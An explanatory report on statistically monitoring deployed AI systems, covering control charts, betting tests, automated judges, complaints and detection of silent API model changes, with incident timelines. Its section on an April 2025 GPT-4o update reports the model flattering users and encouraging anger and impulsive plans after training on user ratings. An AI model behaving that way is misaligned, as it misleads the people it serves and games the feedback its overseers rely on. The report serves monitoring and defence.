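where L plays the part that three plays in a Shewhart chart. Averaging smooths out chance variation, so the limits can be much tighter. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the upper limit in the example settles at 2.43%. When the failure rate rises to 2.6%, the expected value of z climbs from 2% to 2.12% on the first day and 2.22% on the second, and passes the limit on the sixth.

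*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the three charts for normally distributed measurements. Each entry is the average number of points until an alarm, and the top row gives this average for false alarms.

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
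| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The rise from 2% to 2.6% is a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations, and the CUSUM and the EWMA are much better than the Shewhart chart at detecting shifts of this size. The Shewhart chart is better only for large shifts, so many engineers run it alongside a CUSUM. An update that breaks a fifth of all answers will show on any chart the same day.

The textbook also describes a setting that is useful after a repair, when the operator has reason to doubt that the repair worked. Starting the CUSUM at half its threshold instead of zero cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 points to 6.4. The average wait for a false alarm falls only from 465 points to 430.

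### A CUSUM for stated probabilities

The likelihood-ratio method works for any property that two competing models describe, which matters because some AI systems fail in ways that a failure rate doesn't show. A classifier that attaches a probability to each answer is well calibrated if events it rates at 90% happen 90% of the time. An operator who relies on those probabilities needs to know whether the classifier is still well calibrated.

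Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, built a CUSUM for this. They compare the classifier's probability p with an altered one,

g(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where δ multiplies the odds of the event and γ makes the forecasts more or less extreme. Each outcome adds the logarithm of its probability under g divided by its probability under p. In simulations with well-calibrated forecasts, the chart went 205 to 234 time points on average before a false alarm, close to the 200 that its design called for. When the true odds were double the forecast odds, it raised the alarm after 37 time points with one outcome at each, or 20 with three.

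Franck and colleagues also trained an image classifier to tell vehicles from animals, but left out all birds and aeroplanes. They fed it familiar images up to image 3,500, after which half the images showed birds or planes. The alarm came at image 3,533. This was an easy test, because the new images arrived suddenly and in large numbers, and the chart was given the right answer for every image. Detection also depended on a good guess about the direction of the change. Of four charts, each tuned to a different kind of miscalibration, two missed the change.

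### Adjusting a stable process

When a chart shows nothing unusual, the operator should usually leave the process alone. The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* calls needless adjustments for common-cause variation "tampering", and Deming used a funnel to demonstrate the damage they cause.

When someone drops a marble through a funnel at a target on a sheet of paper and it comes to rest slightly off target, a natural response is to move the funnel the same distance in the opposite direction before the next drop. As Reshef summarises in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, this keeps the results stable but spreads them out more than leaving the funnel alone would. Other ways of correcting are worse. If the person always moves the funnel to where the last marble came to rest, the marbles wander further and further from the target.

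Let e_t be the random error of drop t, with variance σ². If the funnel stays over the target, the marble lands at e_t. If someone corrects for every miss, the funnel is at −e_(t−1) for drop t, and the marble lands at e_t − e_(t−1). The variance doubles to 2σ² because each landing now includes the previous drop's error as well as its own.

The same thing can happen to an AI system. Suppose a safety filter receives 1,000 requests a day and refuses an average of 2%, which is the rate its operator wants. Each evening, the operator loosens or tightens the filter to offset that day's full deviation from 2%. The standard deviation of the daily refusal rate rises from 0.44 to 0.63 percentage points, and the rate crosses one of the original three-standard-deviation limits about once a month instead of once a year. The adjustments therefore create extra alarms for the operator to investigate.

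*A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* (Macgregor, 1990) criticizes the experiment, pointing out that constant adjustment has worked very well for decades in industries such as chemicals, where processes run continuously. Adjustment works there because deviations persist. A reactor that is too hot now will probably still be too hot in a minute, whereas each marble's error is independent of the last. Correcting the full deviation reduces variation if the correlation between consecutive deviations is above one half, and increases it if the correlation is lower. An operator can calculate that correlation from past daily rates before deciding whether to make regular adjustments.

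### Why daily testing inflates false alarms

An operator without a control chart might test each day whether the failure rate differs from 2%, and investigate whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the system is stable, this test gives a false alarm on one day in 20. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%.

Pooling the data slows the growth of the false-alarm risk but doesn't stop it, because the tests overlap only in part. If the operator tests all the outputs collected so far each day, the risk still reaches about 19% after ten tests and 32% after 50. With enough tests, a false alarm is certain. The 5% guarantee covers one test at a sample size fixed beforehand, but an operator who checks every day and stops at the first significant result bases the sample size on the data.

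A control chart accounts for repeated checks by using the average time between false alarms, but setting its thresholds requires a known baseline distribution and a measure chosen in advance. An anytime-valid test's guarantee holds no matter when the operator checks the data or decides to stop. Such a test can be built as a series of bets.

Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is 2%. Each failure multiplies the bettor's money by 1.3, and each good output multiplies it by 0.974/0.98. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 1.3 + 0.98 × (0.974/0.98) = 1, so the game is fair. The chance that the bettor's money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, the bettor could make an average profit by stopping at $20, which is impossible in a fair game. An operator who rejects the claim only at $20 can therefore check every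 hour for years with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

These multipliers are the same as in the likelihood ratio above. If the true rate is 2.6%, the bettor's money grows by a factor of about 2.3 on a typical day. But if the rate first stays at 2% for months, the bettor has almost nothing left to bet when the fault begins. Starting a new bettor with $1 every day solves this problem. The richest bettor's total is the CUSUM in another form.

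If the operator waits until the richest bettor has $400, the average time between false alarms is at least 400 days. In the example, this threshold is stricter than necessary and adds about two days to the average detection delay. The benefit is that the bettors may change their bets as they go, as long as they place each one before seeing the next result.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, look for changes that nobody specified in advance. Their software analyzes the texts or images so far, identifies a possible change, and bets that the next item will show it too. The payoff depends on how strongly the new item shows the suspected feature, minus the average for a calibration set collected before monitoring began. A finite calibration set makes the bet only approximately fair, so the guarantee on false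 alarms holds only in the limit as the set grows. In their tests, 30 calibration items were enough to keep false alarms at the intended level.

In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. In another, the share of photographs showing birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%. Monitors that learned what to measure detected both shifts sooner than monitors with a fixed measure, at the same false-alarm rate. One version used yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. It also outperformed a fixed monitor that already had a description of the right topic, because turning a description into a good numerical measure is hard.

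The third experiment used clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe and edited by doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. Zhou and colleagues took notes from the 60 days before and after a known update to the scribe in the rheumatology department. The learning monitors again found the change faster. The language-model version was not the fastest this time, because the update changed the whole structure of the notes rather than one feature. However, the hospital's AI team found the language-model version's questions more useful for deciding what to do.

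Many rheumatologists said that the update had made the notes better. A monitor for change can therefore raise a correct alarm about an improvement, and somebody has to find out whether the change did harm. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest two separate tests. One checks whether the data have changed, and the other checks whether performance has dropped by more than an amount τ that the operator has agreed to tolerate. The tolerance matters most when there is a lot of data. With 100,000 judged outputs a day, the Shewhart limit for a 2% baseline is 2.13%, so a breach may reflect a real shift that is too small to be worth investigating. Dolin and colleagues write about models that predict diagnoses and risks, and they cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered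 with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for monitoring after release.

### When one output affects the next

The formula for σ and the betting method of Zhou and colleagues both assume that outputs fail independently. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this assumption is wrong for language models in use. A user who gets a bad answer rephrases the question, the model reads its own earlier replies, and a tool's result affects the next step.

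Xie therefore describes each interaction as a triple X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t), where P_t is the prompt with its context, R_t the response, and U_t whatever feedback comes back from the user or a tool. The probabilities of the possible responses depend on the prompt and on everything that came before. From each interaction the operator calculates a score Z_t, such as whether the answer was correct, and raises the alarm at the time

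τ = min{ t : W_t(Z_1, …, Z_t) > b }

where W is a detection statistic such as a CUSUM, and the threshold b keeps false alarms acceptably rare while the system behaves normally. A change then means a change in how Z_t behaves given its past, so a bad answer that follows from an earlier bad answer is not by itself evidence of a new fault.

Xie makes an argument about method and reports no experiments, but a calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose the 1,000 judged outputs come from 200 conversations with five outputs each, and the correlation between failures in the same conversation is 0.3. The variance of the daily rate is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what the formula gives. The limits at 3.33% and 0.67% are therefore only two true standard deviations from the mean, so false alarms come about every three weeks instead of once a year.

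One remedy is to count failed conversations instead of failed outputs. Another is to estimate σ from the daily rates. NIST describes a chart that does this by dividing the average absolute difference between consecutive days' rates by 1.128. That estimate includes the extra variation from clustered failures, whatever its cause, as long as separate days are independent.

Monitoring a single long conversation is harder because it offers few data points. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three models on 100-turn dialogues in which they had to track something, such as a budget or a warehouse's stock, and every turn had an exact answer. When the models worked from the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. No detector could establish a baseline, because the decline began at the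 start of the conversation.

Şenol removed this decline to test the detectors fairly, giving the models a correct summary of the situation at every turn, and then made the questions harder at set points. CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o-mini were applied without changes to two other models. Within 33 turns of a change, the rules caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

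The monitor's design was part of the problem. It averaged 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some of the changes came at turn 34. A later version without this delay caught 14 of 18 and 15 of 18. It also gave false alarms in 3 of the 12 Llama dialogues where the difficulty never changed, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

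The rest of the problem is the amount of data. Şenol calculates the smallest drop in accuracy that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% false-alarm risk. For W turns in each of m dialogues, it is

δ = (1.645σ₀ + 0.842σ₁) / √(mW)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer's correctness before and after the drop. With 80% accuracy at first and a window of 20 turns, one dialogue can reveal only a drop of 24 percentage points or more. Six dialogues together can reveal a drop of 10 points, and 18 a drop of 5. A monitor that looks at every turn needs a stricter level for each look, which raises the figure for one dialogue to 38 points. The changes in the experiment were between 10 and 30 points.

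A CUSUM on groups of six dialogues detected every kind of scheduled change in both models, but it gave a false alarm in one of the four groups without a change. Four groups are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The calculation still gives an operator good reason to pool conversations, because a fault in a shared model or prompt affects many of them at once. These monitors also had the correct answer at every turn, which few operators of a working system have.

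### Fixed and moving baselines

Every control chart compares current behavior with a baseline, and a baseline can go out of date. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five AI agents that shared what they knew about 50 questions. The answers to ten of the questions changed over time, as answers about the weather do. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, no better than guessing, while agents that kept learning from each other did much better.

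Helm and colleagues then monitored the learning agents with a chart whose limits came from steps 100 to 300 of the simulation. The group's behaviour gradually moved below those limits, and the chart raised repeated alarms even though the agents were doing what they should. A chart that recalculated its limits from the latest 200 steps gave few such false alarms, but moving baselines can miss slow change.

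The case for a fixed baseline is stronger for a system that is not supposed to learn while in use, such as a support assistant with a fixed prompt. NIST advises against changing limits often, since the chart is meant to compare the present with the past, and accepts only a few reasons to change them. One is a better estimate from at least 30 further points with no known change in the process, and another is a major change that the operator knows about. An operator who switches to a new model version on purpose should therefore measure a new baseline and check that its failure rate is acceptable before using it. If the rate changes for an unknown reason, the operator should keep the old limits until the cause is found.

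## What can operators monitor when nobody checks most outputs?

A control chart needs a count of failures, so somebody has to decide which outputs were wrong. The retailer's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, and reading even a tenth of them is expensive. An operator who can't afford that has to rely on small samples and indirect signals, each of which misses some faults.

| Signal | What it can detect | How soon | What it misses |
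|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Failures that users notice and mind | Once enough users report them | Convincing wrong answers, and users who don't complain |
| Ratings | Changes in users' satisfaction | Once enough users respond | Wrong answers that please users |
| Automated judge | Errors visible in the text it reads | Within minutes | Errors that its instructions don't cover |
| Human review of a sample | Most kinds of error, including new ones | When a failure first lands in the sample | Rare failures |
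| Changes in inputs | New topics or new kinds of user | As soon as requests change | Faults that affect ordinary requests |
| Fixed test prompts | Changes in the model or the software around it | At the next run | Failures on questions outside the set |

### Complaints

The number of complaints depends on the failure rate, the number of users and the share of them who complain. If complaints double, the assistant may have got worse, or the retailer may have made the complaint button easier to find.

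Operators can avoid part of this problem by comparing the people who complain with the people who use the system. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) test whether a group is overrepresented among reports. If customers asking about kettles are 4% of users but send 12% of complaints, they are overrepresented by a factor of three. Let μ₀ be a group's share of users and μ its share of reports. The operator chooses a factor β and tests for evidence that μ is greater than βμ₀.

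An excess of reports shows an excess of harm only under an assumption about who reports. Let ρ be the number of reports per harmful event across all users, and ρ_G the same ratio within group G. The group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate, is then

relative risk = (μ / μ₀) × (ρ / ρ_G)

If a group over-reports by at most a factor of b and is overrepresented in reports by a factor of at least β, its relative risk is at least β/b. In Dai and colleagues' example, a group sends 1.75 times its share of reports, and no group over-reports by more than a factor of 1.25. The group's relative risk is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so it suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

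The operator can't determine b from the reports alone. If the group might be twice as ready to complain as the average user, the same excess shows only that its relative risk is at least 0.875, so the group may be better off than average. A harmed group that rarely complains may never stand out. The operator also has to know each group's share of users. Even then, the test can't detect a fault that harms every group equally, because no group's share of complaints changes.

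Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They compared 29 groups defined by age and sex, using a betting test like the one described for control charts. They set β at 2, assuming that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. A quicker test, whose guarantee against false alarms is only approximate, flagged the men after 34 reports. However, they already knew to look for myocarditis. An operator watching for unknown faults would have to test many kinds of complaint, and so would need stronger evidence for each.

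Dai and colleagues had no database of mortgage complaints, so they simulated one from about 183,000 loan applications that three large American lenders had denied in 2019. They counted applicants as harmed if they were denied despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and considered 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. With β at 1.2, when financially healthy applicants were the most likely to report, the betting test raised its first alarm after 638 reports on average, and the group it flagged had an average true relative risk of 1.70. When the least healthy applicants were the most likely to report, the alarm came after 403 reports and the relative risk was 1.65, so the test still found harmed groups even though most reports came from people who didn't meet the definition of harm. Raising β to 1.8 increased the wait in the first scenario from 638 reports to more than 16,000. Dai and colleagues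 therefore suggest starting with a low β and raising it later.

Complaints can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) give the example of hospital staff whose reports show that an AI scribe makes mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. They recommend a dedicated reporting channel because social media mostly brings up problems that are funny or shocking enough to spread. A mundane fault that affects few customers could go unnoticed there.

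### Ratings

Ratings depend heavily on who responds. Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers are wrong, and 10% of customers who get a wrong answer rate it, compared with 1% of everyone else. The retailer receives about 20 bad ratings and 98 good ones a day, so 17% of ratings are bad. If a new pop-up doubles the response rate among satisfied customers, the share of bad ratings falls to 9% even though the answers are no better. A participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

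A customer who believes a wrong answer may rate it highly. Users' ratings looked favourable for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that turned out to flatter them.

### How often automated judges are wrong

An automated judge is a language model that reads another model's output and decides whether it is acceptable. It can score every answer within minutes. Developers often report how often a judge agrees with people, but when failures are rare, this figure is a poor measure of how well the judge catches them. If 2% of answers are wrong, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect human reviewer 98% of the time.

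In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge and the human labels matched on 43 of 45 responses, but Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.646, where 1 is perfect. Almost all the responses had the same label, so the two would have matched about 87% of the time by chance. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that pooling ratings can also make judges look better than they are. When human raters disagree, combining their ratings into one label often makes automated judges look as good as people.

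Direct counts of missed errors are less encouraging. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used a panel of three models to check a set of grammar test items, 5.5% of which were faulty. The panel flagged 1.7% of the items, so it caught less than a third of the faults even if every flag was right. Judges also differ in whether they miss more errors or raise more false alarms. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, the judge model Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm when it had no examples to follow, while ChatGPT had more false alarms than missed violations.

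A judge's accuracy can vary with the material it checks. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a judge that checked whether products recommended by a model existed in a shop's catalogue. It was wrong on 2.3% of film recommendations, 7.5% of those from the review site Yelp and 21.8% of those from Amazon. Operators therefore have to measure a judge's error rate on their own system's outputs.

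*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares an automated quality check with human review for an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The human reviewers read full transcripts of simulated conversations with the agent. In one batch, the automated check caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, while the human review confirmed 23 defects.

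The judge had flagged many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But its scoring form had only three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. It filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. None of the scores could block a release, because the designers had connected the release check only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. Adding categories for cart errors and connecting them to the check would be an easy fix. Zhang and colleagues expect it to help less with errors that span several turns, such as an agent confirming an order the customer has since changed, because a judge that scores one reply at a time can't detect them.

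The simulated conversations contained more of these difficult cases than ordinary traffic would, so the check might do better with real customers.

### Estimating a failure rate from a judge

Suppose a judge catches 70% of the assistant's wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of its good ones. If 2% of answers are wrong, the judge flags

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.3%

of them, more than three times the true failure rate. If the failure rate then triples to 6%, the flagged share rises only to 8.9%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that every imperfect judge distorts results in this way, overstating low rates and understating high ones. For this judge, the crossover is at about 14%.

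If the operator knows the judge's error rates, it can undo the distortion with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates as

failure rate = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. Here the formula gives (0.063 − 0.05) / 0.65, which is the correct 2%.

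The corrected failure rate is very sensitive to errors in the FPR. If a small sample of human-checked answers puts the FPR at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate is 3.5%, and if the sample puts it at 6.5%, the corrected rate is negative. In the study of product recommendations, three of four corrected rates for films were negative because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from just three examples. A poor judge makes the problem much worse because the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/(TPR − FPR)², according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If a judge never flags anything, as in Zhang and colleagues' batch of 100 conversations, the formula can't recover the failures.

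It may be better to estimate the failure rate from the human-checked answers alone. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, estimating a 2% failure rate to the same precision takes about six times as many human-checked answers with this judge as without it. A judge that correctly classifies 95% of good answers and 95% of bad ones saves human work only if the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. To save work at a 2% failure rate, it would have to be right about 98% of the time. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on people's preferences between chatbot replies was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though a judge on an easier benchmark was.

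The same judge is more useful for detecting change. If the assistant's failure rate rises from 2% to 2.6%, the flagged share rises from 6.3% to 6.7%. With 10,000 judged answers a day, that increase is 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 when staff check 1,000 answers perfectly. A control chart of the flagged share would detect the fault slightly sooner than the staff checks, even if nobody knew the exact failure rate.

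The operator can set a limit on the flagged share by applying the correction in reverse, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If the retailer accepts a failure rate of up to 3%, the limit is 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.03, or just under 7%.

Both uses assume that the judge's error rates stay the same. The formula still works if the assistant gets worse, as long as the judge catches the same share of wrong answers as before. But a new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot, or write good answers in a style the judge tends to mark wrong. So the operator should have people check a fresh sample before comparing the new model with the old one.

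### Human review of samples

People can recognise failures that nobody listed in advance, but a small sample will usually miss a rare one. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and staff read 100 of them at random. If a fault spoils one answer in 1,000, staff will see the first bad answer after about ten days on average. By then the assistant will have given about 100 bad answers.

A judge can direct reviewers to the right answers. In the example, 140 of the 630 answers flagged each day are wrong, or about two in nine, compared with one in 50 among all answers. Staff who read only flagged answers would never see the 60 wrong answers a day that the judge passes, so they also need a random sample of the rest. The overall failure rate is then

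flagged share × failure rate among flagged + unflagged share × failure rate among unflagged

which doesn't depend on knowing the judge's error rates.

Reviewers also miss defects. When two people independently read 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and eight of those conversations were the same. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. If two people read part of the sample, the operator can roughly estimate how many defects a single reviewer misses.

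### Changes in inputs

An operator can monitor requests without knowing whether any answer was right. Suppose the retailer starts selling a coffee machine that the assistant knows little about. Questions about it make up 5% of requests and fail 20% of the time, while the rest still fail 2% of the time. The overall failure rate rises to 2.9%. That increase might take days to show on a chart of checked answers, but the 500 questions about coffee machines are obvious on the first day.

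The users can change too. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted to know who was using a system, because a mistake matters more if the user is a child or a doctor.

A change in inputs is only a reason to check the answers, since the assistant may handle the new questions well. Monitoring inputs also can't detect a faulty update that spoils answers to the usual questions, because the questions haven't changed.

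### Fixed test prompts

The operator can detect a faulty update by sending the assistant the same questions at regular intervals and comparing its answers with known correct ones. Because the questions stay the same, a sustained fall in accuracy points to a change in the system. A test that runs through the whole assistant can catch a bad prompt or a corrupted document as well as a changed model. But it will catch the corrupted kettle policy only if one of the questions is about that kettle.

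Running many questions often is expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) also points out that models may have seen public benchmark questions in training. It instead compares features of a model's writing, such as vocabulary and emotional tone, and uses a statistical test to decide whether two collections of text came from the same model. This method distinguished between several OpenAI models without anyone marking answers as right or wrong.

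### Detecting an unannounced model change

A customer who rents a model through an API may want to know only whether the provider has changed it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a way to test this for a few cents a year. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. A change to the model's weights usually shifts these numbers slightly, even if the text stays the same.

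The test has four steps:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat this several times in each of two periods, because the numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period, take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average those differences over all tokens. Call the result S.
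4. Shuffle the readings between the two periods many times and recalculate S each time. If a shuffle rarely produces an S as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 versions of five small open models, each altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise. The table compares the method with two older ones. Accuracy is measured by AUC, the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The costs are for hourly tests at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

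| Method | Accuracy (AUC) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The new method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

They then sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for more than four months in 2025. For every hour they compared two adjacent windows of 24 readings, so a change would normally show within about a day. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from seven of the ten providers. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint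 per year, ranging from none at OpenAI to 2.2 at Fireworks. All but three of the changes affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

These are suspected changes because no provider confirmed one. Chauvin and colleagues asked four of them about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius wouldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

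The method's main limitation is that few APIs return the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could get them from only 23% of the endpoints available to them through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers.

A second method needs only the output tokens. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. By the sampling formula given earlier, if the gap between two leading tokens' scores is d, the higher one has probability

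1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

At a temperature of 1, widening the gap between two answers' logits from 0 to 0.02 raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer from 50% to only 50.5%, but at a temperature of 0.01 it raises it to 88%. At very low temperatures, a tiny change in the weights can therefore turn an even split between two answers into the same answer nearly every time. If the prompt doesn't produce a tie, the model gives the same answer before and after the change, so the test doesn't detect it.

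To find such prompts, they send many short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce different answers. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline, then later sample each three times to check for a change. They use five because a single prompt whose answers split evenly between two options would give three identical answers a quarter of the time. Five independent prompts like this would all do so only about once in 1,000 checks.

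At a cost of $2.20 a year, this method had an AUC of 0.9, while the best older method that used only output tokens had 0.61. In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. They counted a change only after it had lasted four days, so this trial was slower to detect changes than the hourly one. The method needs tied prompts, which they found for 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints.

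Both methods detect changes, but not all changes are harmful. New GPUs or faster software can alter the probabilities without making the answers worse, and an update may improve the answers. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably only a change in how the software converted tokens into text, because the probabilities stayed the same. A clean result doesn't prove that nothing changed, because both methods look only at the start of an answer and could miss a change that makes the model stop writing too early. After an alarm, the customer should run its own test questions and compare the failure rate with the highest rate it accepts.

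### What happens after an alarm

The retailer can interpret a flagged share of 8.9% only if it knows that 6.3% is normal and has decided how large a rise calls for action. Many practitioners seem to lack such a baseline and threshold. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Workshop participants reported lacking both, and one said that it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how".

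Some also had no procedure for responding. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The coffee agent's unused bug notes are an example of the result. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not survey operators, so their findings don't show how common these gaps are.

An operator can partly make up for unchecked outputs by recording, before launch, each signal's normal level, the level that triggers a review, and the person who has to respond.

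## How long did AI companies take to find the fault behind scattered complaints?

AI companies have published enough dates to reconstruct several cases in which complaints led them to a fault. In July 2025, xAI took 16 hours after a bad update to disable its chatbot Grok on the social network X. OpenAI took three days to start correcting a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Anthropic took between 4 and 34 days to reverse each of three changes that had made its coding agent worse. The companies took longer to react when each bad answer looked like an ordinary mistake than when one reply was enough to show that something had broken.

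### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model praised users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this behavior to training. In reinforcement learning, several reward signals score a model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

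The timeline runs as follows:

- Before launch: some expert testers report that the model's behaviour feels "slightly off". Most other test results look good.
- 24–25 April, Thursday and Friday: OpenAI releases the update to all users.
- 27 April, Sunday: after two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI concludes that the model isn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changes the system prompt to limit the harm.
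- 28 April, Monday: OpenAI starts returning to the previous model. This takes about 24 hours, because engineers want to keep the service stable.

OpenAI therefore contained the fault about three days after the release began and fully repaired it after about five. The fault was in the model's weights, but OpenAI could reduce its effects quickly by editing the prompt. Speed mattered because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

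The testers had given the first warning before anyone outside the company was affected. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related behaviour, such as models that mirror their users. It had to weigh the testers' vague impression against good evaluation scores and a successful A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users trying the new model with those of people using the old one. OpenAI launched the model and later said this was "the wrong call".

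The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model trained this way will probably be rated well whether or not its answers are any better.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. Now problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can also block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It promised to announce even subtle updates, which it had not done in advance for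 this one because it expected users to notice little difference.

### Three changes that looked like one

Nearly a year later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to complain that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
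| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. The changes affected different users at different times, so the product seemed to have become worse in no consistent way. Repairs would also have been hard to recognise. After Anthropic restored the old reasoning setting on 7 April, users affected by the bug would have kept getting poor results for another three days.

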